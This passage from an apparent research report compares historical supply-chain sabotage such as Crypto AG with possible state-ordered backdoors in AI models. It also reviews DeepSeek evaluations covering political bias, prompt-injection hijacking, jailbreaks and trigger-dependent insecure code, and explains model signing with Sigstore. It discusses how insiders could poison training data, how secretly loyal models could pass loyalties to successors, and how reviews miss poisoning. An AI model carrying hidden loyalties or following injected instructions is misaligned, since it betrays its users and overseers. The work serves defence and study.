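The two operations in which the supplier cooperated with the agency, or at least did business with it, lasted far longer than the infiltrations of SolarWinds and XZ Utils. One reason is that nobody in charge at either supplier was looking for the weakness, and Crypto AG's managers explained it away. Another is that both weaknesses let an agency read traffic by listening, so the agency sent nothing to the victim's network that an investigator could have found. By contrast, the SolarWinds intruders had to send commands to the company's customers, and the XZ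 Utils backdoor slowed down the machines it was on.

Published suspicions also had little effect. Customers kept buying from Crypto AG after 1995, and RSA kept Dual_EC_DRBG as its default after 2007, because the evidence fell short of proof and changing suppliers or software took effort.

### Who at an AI developer would have to know

Banerjee and Aarne's report, discussed in the first section, ranks states as the most likely to tamper with advanced AI models, because they have the motive, the money and a record of sabotaging other important technology. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try but less likely than states to succeed. They mostly set aside criminals, who have easier ways to make money. They base the ranking on reasoning rather than a count of cases, and they have American companies and foreign adversaries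 in mind. They say that fear of retaliation restrains states, but a government that asks a company in its own country for help has much less retaliation to fear.

The number of insiders needed depends on where the backdoor is inserted. Poisoning public web text requires none, but the later stages of training, which shape how the model behaves, mostly use private data. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that poisoning this data generally requires an insider, and suspect that developers check it less carefully than web text. One engineer with permission to add training examples might be enough for a simple backdoor, given how few documents Souly and colleagues needed to create one. One person who can replace the finished weights just before release could also insert a backdoor.

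Colleagues might see the poisoned examples, as Crypto AG's engineers saw the weak algorithms. Caflisch could tell that an algorithm was bad by testing it, but poisoned examples may be harder to detect. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which a language model reviewed a poisoned dataset. The model was told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it was meant to teach, and it still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. A human reviewer with no such warning would probably do worse.

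A lone engineer would have more trouble keeping a backdoor in place than planting it. Developers train and release new models every few months, and the engineer would have to plant the backdoor again in each one without attracting attention. Crypto AG's owners had the same difficulty whenever the company designed a new machine, and solved it with a chief executive who could overrule the engineers and an adviser who could out-argue them. Banerjee and Aarne see a similar danger in executives at AI companies, who can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Two or three people in the right posts could sustain a backdoor for years, whereas one junior employee could probably manage it for one release.

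Automation could reduce the number further. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how someone might make an AI system secretly loyal. They think the most likely beneficiary is an executive of a leading AI company, but they also name foreign adversaries. They think that giving a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing would have been very hard in 2025, because it would have taken a great deal of technical work. If AI systems take over most of a company's research, however, an executive could have them do that work, with few human colleagues left to see it. A secretly loyal system could then pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to train, so nobody would have to start again with each release.

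Crypto AG's history supports the part of this argument about colleagues, since the people who came closest to exposing the operation from inside were engineers doing their jobs well. An AI system that follows instructions might not repair the machines, as an engineer did in Damascus. But it would normally leave a detailed log of its actions, which other AI systems could read. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that detection will also improve, but they worry that outside auditors may have weaker AI systems than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the model and its training data.

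Whether secret loyalties are already possible depends on the definition. Banerjee and Aarne mean a model that plans on its master's behalf, and they thought that models could not yet do this. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, includes any undisclosed tendency to serve somebody's interests. It says that researchers can already train such loyalties into open-weight models, and that auditors who only question the model miss them. This simpler kind would already be useful to a state that wanted slanted advice or summaries. An online essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, predicts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time those companies automate their research. This forecast is plausible, since intelligence services recruit people in industries they care about.

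A developer can keep a single insider from planting a backdoor alone by requiring several people to approve any change to the training data and any model release. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this, along with an independent check that the released model matches the approved one. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* proposes strict access limits for executives too. These rules work well against a junior engineer but less well against a chief executive who can choose the approvers.

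### What exposure would cost the company

Crypto AG survived the scandal of the 1990s, but it no longer made a profit and would have failed without American money. Its owners still sold the remaining assets for an estimated $50 million to $70 million in 2018, before the truth came out. Afterwards, the buyer of the international business said the purchase was probably one of the most stupid decisions of his career. Before the story broke, the Swiss economics ministry had suspended the successor companies' general export licences, apparently to avoid bad press. GPDel thought the suspension had no proper legal basis. RSA stayed in business but lost some speakers from its annual conference and a good deal of trust among cryptographers. SolarWinds paid $26 million to settle with its shareholders and kept most of its customers.

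An exposed AI developer would probably lose customers faster than a maker of cipher machines. A government with cipher machines in every embassy needed years to replace them, while a company that rents a model can often switch to a competitor's in days. The developer's engineers could also leave for a competitor. Firms that had built products on the model would be harmed too, and might sue. These risks should make a successful company reluctant to cooperate. It has less reason to refuse if the state can pay for the losses, as the CIA did, or if refusing would hurt it more than exposure would.

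The risk to the people involved depends on which government they help. An employee who plants a backdoor in an American company's product for a foreign government can go to prison for economic espionage, according to Banerjee and Aarne. An executive who does it at the request of their own government might reasonably expect protection. None of the people who ran Crypto AG is known to have gone to prison for it.

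### Why the comparison may fail

Crypto AG could sell secure machines to some countries and rigged ones to others, but a developer that publishes an open-weight model gives everyone the same file, including its own government and companies in its own country. A trigger can limit whom the backdoor harms, but everyone who downloads the model still has the evidence. A company that secretly worked with an intelligence agency would be closer to Crypto AG if it ran the model on its own servers, where it could serve different versions to different customers and later delete the altered one.

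The agencies that used Crypto AG also knew exactly what the weakness did, because their own mathematicians had designed it. A backdoor trained into an AI model is less exact and may not survive a customer's fine-tuning. Using it can also leave traces, whereas the NSA only had to intercept communications. Checkoway and colleagues found in 2014 that even Dual_EC_DRBG was fragile in practice. A bug in OpenSSL, a popular library, stopped its version of the generator from working at all, and nobody seems to have noticed because nobody was using it.

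More people can examine a popular open-weight AI model than could examine a Crypto AG machine, but each of them learns less from it. Thousands of researchers can test the model and publish their results, whereas buyers of cipher machines had few ways of sharing what they found. However, an expert could find the flaw in a Crypto AG machine by studying its design, and nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way. Cryptographers have also described backdoors in models that no practical test could detect.

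The objections about separate versions and passive listening seem the strongest. They suggest that a state would gain less from an open-weight model than the CIA gained from Crypto AG, and would use it more sparingly. But they don't make the secret any harder to keep inside the company, and the history suggests that companies can keep such secrets.

Known cases are also a poor sample. Writing about sabotage, Banerjee points out that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears of, since neither the attacker nor the victim wants to publicize them. The lifetimes in the table come only from exposed operations, so they are no basis for estimating how long a typical operation lasts or how many are running. The lack of a proven case at an AI company is also weak evidence that none exists. By 1990, the CIA and the BND had owned Crypto AG for twenty years, and nobody had publicly proved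 any wrongdoing by the company.

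## DeepSeek: what tests of a suspected developer have shown

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025. It spread quickly, and within weeks several governments had restricted the company's products. Security companies, academics and a US government laboratory have since tested its models, so DeepSeek is a good case for studying what outsiders can learn about a developer they suspect.

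Critics of Chinese AI developers tend to conflate four claims that each need their own evidence: that Chinese law could force a developer to help the state, that Chinese models repeat the government's political line, that attackers can easily take over agents built on those models, and that the models contain deliberate backdoors. A developer that obeys a published censorship rule will produce a biased model, and one that does little safety training will produce a model that is easy to hijack, even if neither has planted a backdoor.

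### What Chinese law could require

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help, and Article 28 penalises anyone who obstructs them. Critics conclude that an agency could ask DeepSeek to alter a model, and that the company could neither refuse nor warn its users.

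Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 requires. It includes the words "in accordance with the law", Article 8 requires the agencies to protect the lawful rights of organisations, and the law does not mention sabotaging a product. In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei gave US regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that Chinese law did not oblige Huawei to plant backdoors. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording mattered less than whether a court would protect a company that refused. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, thinks foreigners read too much into Article 7, but also that the Chinese authorities can pressure a company without it.

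Clarke and Daum disagree about what Article 7 means, but their views have much the same implication for a user of DeepSeek's models. Whoever is right, a Chinese company that received such a request would probably find it hard to refuse. This shows what the state could ask for, but it is not evidence that the state has asked.

### American powers and Chinese accusations

Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the United States can also secretly compel American communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners abroad and keep the collection secret. Yahoo fought an order under a predecessor of this law and lost in 2008, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The threat became public in 2014.

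That law covers access to communications and does not expressly let the government make a developer train a flaw into a model. It is less clear whether the government could use another law to do so. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple, under the All Writs Act of 1789, to write software that would help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused and publicly challenged the order. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it.

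An American company has a better chance of resisting its government than a Chinese one does. That may not reassure a customer in Brazil or India much, because Section 702 targets foreigners and the court that supervises it works mostly in secret. A government also doesn't need a legal order if the company is willing to help, as Crypto AG's managers were.

Chinese officials have made similar accusations against American suppliers. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts, whom it did not name, had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. In 2023,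 the regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the memory-chip maker Micron, citing serious security problems that it did not describe.

The regulator published no technical evidence against Nvidia. It inferred the risk from what American politicians wanted, much as DeepSeek's critics infer a risk from Article 7. But China has some reason for suspicion. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described NSA staff intercepting American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and adding surveillance implants, which they could do without the manufacturers' knowledge.

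### Political bias

The claim of political bias has the best evidence. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with a group of baseline models. The researchers wrote 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China, in ten categories, and collected 800 answers. They measured how far each model's answers deviated from those of the baseline models, without judging which answers were correct. R1 deviated more than the baselines in every category. On 100 questions about sensitive subjects in American politics, no model deviated significantly.

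The baseline models were mostly Western, so R1's score measures how much its answers differ from those of Western models rather than their accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that Asian baselines might have given a different result. They also tested a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service, and it did not deviate on the Chinese questions. The difference could come from the host's settings, a filter or a change to the model, so results from one service offering "DeepSeek-R1" may not apply to another.

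The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has its own test, which compares models' answers with a list of Chinese Communist Party talking points. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American models. iHLS, a security news site, reports that the test had 190 questions and that the pattern was the same in English and Chinese.

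The next Chinese model that CAISI tested behaved differently. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, about as many as DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated version of R1. In English it agreed with 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic with very few. An evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of the bias. (CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these percentages aren't comparable with the earlier DeepSeek results.)

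Researchers can also find traces of this bias inside a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for comparing the internal workings of two models and finding features, or patterns of internal activity, that only one of them has. The paper reports a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in a DeepSeek-R1 model and another in Qwen3. To measure how much these features affected the models' answers, the researchers used 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Taiwan and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

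China's 2023 rules for generative AI services can explain the bias without a secret order. They require services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines national unity. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) notes that these requirements match the way DeepSeek's models control content. The rules also require providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, which could help an intelligence agency learn where a change would go unnoticed.

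Models from outside China can also have a political slant. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025), a newsletter about CrowdStrike's research, compares DeepSeek with Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

### How easily attackers can hijack the models

An agent is hijacked when it follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, such as an email. CAISI tested for this in its 2025 evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents based on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

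CAISI also tried a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training. R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. NIST published these figures with a statement from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to win, so its choice of comparisons warrants some caution. But the gaps are large, and other researchers can download the same models and test them.

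Anyone can exploit DeepSeek's vulnerability to hijacking, including China's rivals, so it gives little reason to suspect a backdoor. If anything, it makes a backdoor less necessary, because a state that wanted to control someone's DeepSeek agent could email it malicious instructions.

A later Chinese model resisted hijacking much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers the model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each of four malicious tasks and three places to hide the instructions: emails, calendar events and documents. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept devising new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones. CAISI has also stressed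 that hijacking tests need to keep changing because attackers adapt. A 2025 result for DeepSeek therefore shouldn't be applied to every Chinese model of 2026.

CAISI's other 2026 evaluations were narrower. Its May report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered ability and cost, and put the model about eight months behind the best American ones (CAISI, 2026). CAISI published nothing on the model's political bias or its resistance to hijacking. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. That makes the model more useful to criminals, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot hid anything in it.

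Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about these omissions in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August 2026. Khanna (2026) wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had, in its AI plan, told CAISI to study them. He was criticizing a Republican administration, but the 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do lack such findings. They also don't include a test for backdoors.

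### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1's code

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to write insecure code when the prompt mentioned a subject that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Of the results from tests of DeepSeek's models, this one most resembles a backdoor.

The researchers ran the full 671-billion-parameter model themselves, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the answers. They wrote 50 programming tasks, covering areas such as databases and cryptography, and combined each with 121 versions of the model's standing instructions. The plain version told the model it was a coding assistant. The others added a customer, a place or group, or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". None of these additions was relevant to the task. The researchers ran every combination five times,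 which gave 30,250 answers per model. Another language model scored each answer from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person had also scored, the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

With the plain instructions, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. When R1 was told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

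The post also reports that when R1 was asked for code to handle payments for a financial institution in Tibet, it wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the code. The PHP it produced would not run, though the output included a claim that it followed PayPal's best practices. In a larger test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group with a working sign-up form and an administration page that anyone could open. CrowdStrike repeated this test several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club had much less serious flaws.

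R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always agreed. The reasoning R1 writes out before it answers often contained a complete plan for the task, and sometimes a remark that the group was sensitive, but R1 then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the weights without an outside filter, so the refusal must have come from the model itself.

The comparison with other models is the weakest part of the post. CrowdStrike doesn't name the two Western open-weight models, describing them only as a 70-billion-parameter model that does not reason step by step and a newer 120-billion-parameter one that does. It gives their results for the plain instructions but no figures for the political ones, so a reader can't tell how much a mention of Tibet changed the code they wrote. CrowdStrike also tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1, made by training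 an existing model on R1's answers, and found that it often had stronger biases than R1 itself. If so, the bias can pass to a model that started out without it.

The Tibet figure also rests on only 250 answers, the number produced by each version of the instructions. A rate of 27.2% means 68 of them were vulnerable, about 20 more than expected at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, and each answer is independent, chance alone would produce one or two increases this large among the 120 altered versions. A consistent pattern across many versions would be better evidence. CrowdStrike says mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet made the code significantly less secure, but it does not publish the combined rates.

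At least one group has tried to reproduce the result and failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes several attempts with different tasks and scoring methods, including a prompt in which the customer openly promoted Falun Gong. The group warned that CrowdStrike had left out many details and that no one in the group had a security background. In one experiment, the judge rated 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without political terms, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who read some of the answers agreed that the code was insecure. CrowdStrike's corresponding rate was 19%, so the two groups probably set tasks of different difficulty or used different standards, and the failed attempt does not refute the original result. Until CrowdStrike publishes its tasks and answers, the effect remains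 plausible but unconfirmed.

CrowdStrike's researchers do not claim to know the cause, but they think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. They suggest emergent misalignment as a possible explanation, in which training a model to behave a certain way in one area unexpectedly changes its behaviour in others. If DeepSeek trained R1 to follow the party line, R1 may have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and may do worse work when they appear.

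This explanation is reasonable, and the refusals support it, because a saboteur is unlikely to want the model to attract attention by refusing almost half the requests. The size of the effect is weaker evidence. Eight points is far less than the effect of backdoors researchers plant in the laboratory, but a careful saboteur might want a small increase that looked like ordinary error. Either way, a Uyghur organisation would be wise to have someone check the code.

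### Public text that may have altered DeepSeek-R1

Pliny the Liberator made the best-known claim that an outsider planted a backdoor in a DeepSeek model. Over several months, he had published a collection of jailbreaks on GitHub for more than 25 models. In January 2025, he found that a short request mentioning his work made R1 drop its safety rules. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) argue that R1 had learned this from the GitHub collection during training, and emphasise that the request worked without a live internet connection. They also say that an acquaintance predicted in July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models.

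Banerjee and Aarne treat this as an established attack, but Figueroa and Pliny infer the cause only from the model's behaviour. DeepSeek has not released R1's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the data includes the collection.

There are simpler explanations. The request asked the model to break its rules, and CAISI later found a version of R1 very easy to jailbreak by ordinary means. Pliny was also well known by then, so R1 could have learned what he does from news stories and social media. Figueroa and Pliny report no control experiment, such as trying the same request with an invented name or with a model trained before the collection existed. Their explanation would be much stronger if only Pliny's name worked, and only on newer models.

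A similar case from the same weeks had a different cause. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* reports that Pliny got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics. By his own account, the model's search tool had fetched instructions that he had put on the web months earlier. The text reached the model while it was answering, so it did not need to be in the training data. Ruling this out for R1 would require running the weights on a computer with no network connection, which anyone with enough hardware can do.

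Text on GitHub could plausibly have influenced R1, given how few documents Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in their experiment, but Pliny's case does not prove that it did. If he was right, an agency in any country could have done the same thing without DeepSeek's knowledge.

### What governments have restricted, and why

Most of the early restrictions applied to DeepSeek's app and online services, which send what users type to the company's servers.

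| Government | Date | Restriction | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | Inadequate answers about what it collected and where it kept it |
| Taiwan | January 2025 | Barred public agencies from using it | Information security and data leaving Taiwan |
| Australia | February 2025 | Removed its products from government systems | An unacceptable security risk |
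| South Korea | February 2025 | Suspended new downloads of the app until April | Failure to comply with privacy law |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Barred state bodies from using its products | Handling of data, and the legal and political environment in China |

The US defence act passed in December 2025 went further by directing the Defense Department to exclude from its systems AI developed by DeepSeek or by High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it. The ban covers the model as well as the app, so it still applies when a copy of the model runs on an American server.

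None of these governments justified its decision with a published finding of a backdoor in the weights. Their concerns about data are well founded whatever the model contains, because a company in China receives users' messages and Chinese authorities could demand them. The Czech authorities distinguished DeepSeek's service from its open models, which they exempted if an agency ran them locally, with no contact with the company's servers.

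A government that buys AI for sensitive work may reasonably reject a supplier without proof of sabotage, because it could not detect sabotage if it occurred. But by that standard, other countries have grounds to reject American models, and China could defend its treatment of Nvidia.

### Whether running the weights locally answers the concern

Defenders of Chinese open-weight models reply that users can download the weights, inspect them and run them on a computer with no connection to China. Running the model on an isolated computer does resolve the concern about data, because the computer cannot send a user's messages to China, whatever the model was trained to do.

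Isolating a model does not help with answers that are harmful in themselves. CrowdStrike found the insecure code and the refusals while running the weights itself, without DeepSeek's app. If a company runs R1 on an isolated computer and then installs the code it writes on a public website, any flaw in the code ends up on the website. Isolation does not prevent hijacking either, because the malicious instructions arrive in an email from outside and the agent needs access to email to be useful.

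HiddenLayer's *Exposing the Security Risks of DeepSeek-R1* compared the hashes of files in the R1 repository with those of an earlier DeepSeek model, V3. Two Python files that define the model's structure and an index of its weights matched exactly. This supports DeepSeek's statement that it built R1 on V3's design. The matches don't show what R1 learned, because the index lists only where each block of weights is stored.

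The work on internal features found signs of political bias. But bias is fairly easy to find because evaluators know which subjects to ask about and the model reacts to them every time. To find a backdoor, they would have to guess the trigger or hope that the backdoor leaves a trace in the weights even while it is inactive. CrowdStrike could find the triggers it reported because, as its researchers admit, political biases were easy to anticipate. They would have had no reason to try a trigger such as the name of one water company's database.

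Users can also change an open model once they know what they dislike about it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a US Senate hearing in May 2025 that the company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app, because of data security and propaganda. Microsoft nevertheless offered R1 to its cloud customers, and Smith said it had changed the model to remove harmful side effects, but he did not explain how. Retraining can reduce a known bias, but the *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that it may not remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

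### The state of public proof

None of these tests has shown that a state ordered a backdoor in released weights. Most could not have shown this, because CAISI's evaluations measured ability, safeguards, hijacking and political bias, and the academic work looked for bias. CrowdStrike found behaviour that depends on a trigger and would endanger the people it affects, but its researchers doubt that it was intentional. Pliny's claim, if true, concerns one man with a GitHub account rather than a state.

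To prove the accusation, investigators would first need to find a trigger that reliably produces the harmful behaviour in the published weights, so that others could confirm it. They would then have to rule out an accident of training. This is hard when the behaviour fits the developer's known biases, but easier when it is specific and useful, such as sending passwords to a particular address. To learn who ordered the backdoor, they would probably also need documents or a witness from inside the company, as was the case with Crypto AG.

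DeepSeek would find it almost as hard to prove its innocence. It could release R1's training data and a full record of how it trained the model, and let outsiders search them for poisoned examples. But retraining a model of that size to check that the record is accurate would cost millions of dollars, and the new weights would probably not match the old ones exactly because of small differences between computers.

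## Signatures, hashes and file checks

Test results for DeepSeek's models apply to a user's copy only if that copy is identical to the file DeepSeek released. If a developer has published a way to check, users can be almost certain whether their copy matches the original.

### Hashes and fixed versions

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number. The most common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same result, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as an existing one, so if a download has the same hash as the developer's file, the two files are the same.

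The user has to get the developer's hash from a trustworthy source. An intruder who replaced the file on a hub may also have replaced the hash on the model's page, so a hash from the developer's website or the user's records is better evidence.

Version pinning also depends on hashes. Hugging Face gives every version of a repository an identifier computed from its contents, and a program that requests a specific identifier gets that version or an error. Pinning the identifier is safer than pinning a label such as "v2.0", because anyone with write permission can move a label to different files. Pinning would have kept out the later template changes that Düzgün (2026) describes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. It also keeps out the developer's corrections, so a company must occasionally move to a new version and decide each time whether to trust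 the publisher.

### Signing a model

To sign files, a developer creates two matching keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A signing program combines the private key with a file's hash to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signer held the private key. The user needs a trustworthy source only once, for the public key, instead of for each new hash.

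The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signing program computes a hash for each file in the release, including the weights, settings and vocabulary. It signs a list of all the hashes and saves the list and signature in a small separate file. To verify the model, another program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature.

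Signing the whole set of files matters because an attacker may leave the weights unchanged and alter something else, such as the chat template. That would change the hash of the file that contains the template.

A private key that a company uses for years is a tempting thing to steal. Sigstore, a free signing service that began with ordinary software, avoids the need for one:

1. An employee, or the company's build system, logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub.
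2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a newly made key to that identity for about ten minutes.
3. The program signs the list of hashes and discards the key.
4. It records the signature in a public log.

According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a user who verifies a model states which identity should have signed it and which provider should have vouched for that identity. The program then checks that the certificate names both, that the signature entered the log while the certificate was valid, and that the files match the signature.

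Anyone can read the log, and its operator can add entries but cannot change old ones without being noticed. The operator combines the hashes of the entries in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single hash covers the whole log. Outsiders keep copies of that final hash, which would no longer match if anyone altered or deleted an entry. Proving that one entry is in a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* hashes, or 30 for a billion entries. *Sentry* (2025) uses the same combination of signature, certificate and log for datasets as well as models.

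A public log is particularly useful against a developer that secretly works with a state and might send a backdoored version to one customer and a clean one to everyone else. If customers accept only signatures that appear in the log, the backdoored version must have its own entry, and an outsider could ask why there are two. But the log holds hashes and identities, so the outsider couldn't learn from it what the extra release contained. The OpenSSF format also allows signing with private keys, company certificates and private Sigstore services, none of which has to leave a public record.

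A signature covers whatever files the signer had. If a colleague had already swapped the model's weights, the developer would sign the swapped ones. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) therefore slightly overstates what signing shows when it describes a verified model as "exactly what was intended by its creators".

### Who signs, and who checks

Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its catalogue, NGC, since March 2025, and claims that this made NGC the first major hub to offer signatures. Its example is a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. Users verify the copy with Nvidia's certificate, so the check shows that Nvidia published the file, but not that it matches the one Meta released. To check that, they would need a signature or hash from Meta.

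*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21%), and only two verified organisations had any. Individual users signed these changes themselves, using an older method than the OpenSSF format. There seems to be no newer count, so the share of Hugging Face's three million models that have a signature today is unknown.

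Even those signatures offered little protection against an intruder who controlled the hub. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) noted that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the hub's web pages to learn whether a signature was valid. An intruder could have changed those pages.

Signatures also help only if somebody checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers have begun to sign their models, but that checking signatures when a server downloads a model is still manual. An add-on from the Sigstore project, which Red Hat distributes, checks the signature before a model starts, but a company has to install it and mark which programs it applies to.

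### One company's download

Suppose an insurance company wants to use an open-weight model to sort claims. The developer publishes the model on Hugging Face and signs each release through Sigstore. An engineer at the insurer chooses a version, records its identifier, and checks the developer's website for the identity that signs the releases. She downloads the files and the signature to a test machine and runs the verification program, which reports a match. She saves the hashes and puts the approved copy on an internal server, the only place from which the company's other systems load the model. Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* describes a similar procedure for Nvidia's own catalogue, with an exact version tag, a signature file, a certificate and a program that stops with an error if anything differs.

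If an intruder then breaks into the hub and replaces the weights, the insurer's internal copy is unaffected. If the engineer downloads the version again, verification fails because the new file's hash does not match the signed list. The intruder could rewrite the list, but then the signature would not match it. The intruder could still fool a careless user by deleting the signature, if the user assumes the model was never signed, so the insurer must treat a missing signature as a failure. The intruder could also substitute an older release that has a known flaw but carries the developer's real signature. A check of the signer's identity alone would accept that release, but its identifier and hashes would not match the saved ones.

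The user's copy of the certificate or expected identity needs protection too. Nvidia's instructions have users download its certificate from the same catalogue service as the model. Somebody who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A company that had saved the original certificate would notice that the new signature did not match it.

If a thief steals the developer's access token instead, they can upload a new version with a backdoor under the developer's real name. The insurer keeps using the pinned version. When the engineer next considers an update, the signature check fails, because the token lets the thief change files on the hub but not sign as the developer. The check won't catch the backdoor if the developer's automated build system signs whatever it receives and the thief can also submit files to that system. The SolarWinds intruders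 succeeded in much this way, because the company signed the updates they had altered.

A thief with the signing key, or with control of the login that Sigstore relies on, can make a backdoored version that passes the signature check. They still need a way to deliver it, such as a stolen token. The pinned version protects the insurer until it updates, and then the engineer has no technical reason to reject the new one. A thief with a traditional key can sign a file in private and give it to a single target. Sigstore records the signature in the public log, so a developer that monitors the log can spot a release it didn't make. The developer would then have to warn its users, who may already be running the model.

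In the last case, the developer planted the backdoor before release. The version identifier, hashes, signature and log entry all pass inspection, because the insurer has received exactly the file that the developer meant to send. Similarly, it would not have helped Crypto AG's customers to verify that their machines came from Crypto AG. The signature may still be useful if the backdoor is discovered years later, because the developer cannot easily claim that somebody else made the file.

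### Converted copies

The insurer used the developer's own files, but many people run a quantised copy made by somebody else, which a signature on the original does not cover. The converter could sign the copy, but as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a dishonest converter can also produce a valid signature for a backdoored copy. To show that the copy is faithful, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get the same file.

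Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no weights. None of the other 198 recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the conversion exactly. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of them. The people who converted the models had left out details of how they built the conversion software, such as the compiler and its settings, and the GGUF format has no place for them.

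Such details matter because processors differ in when they round. Some calculate *ab* + *c* in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The tiny difference can change the scale that the software chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers stored in the file. Two honest people can thus convert the same model and get files with different hashes.

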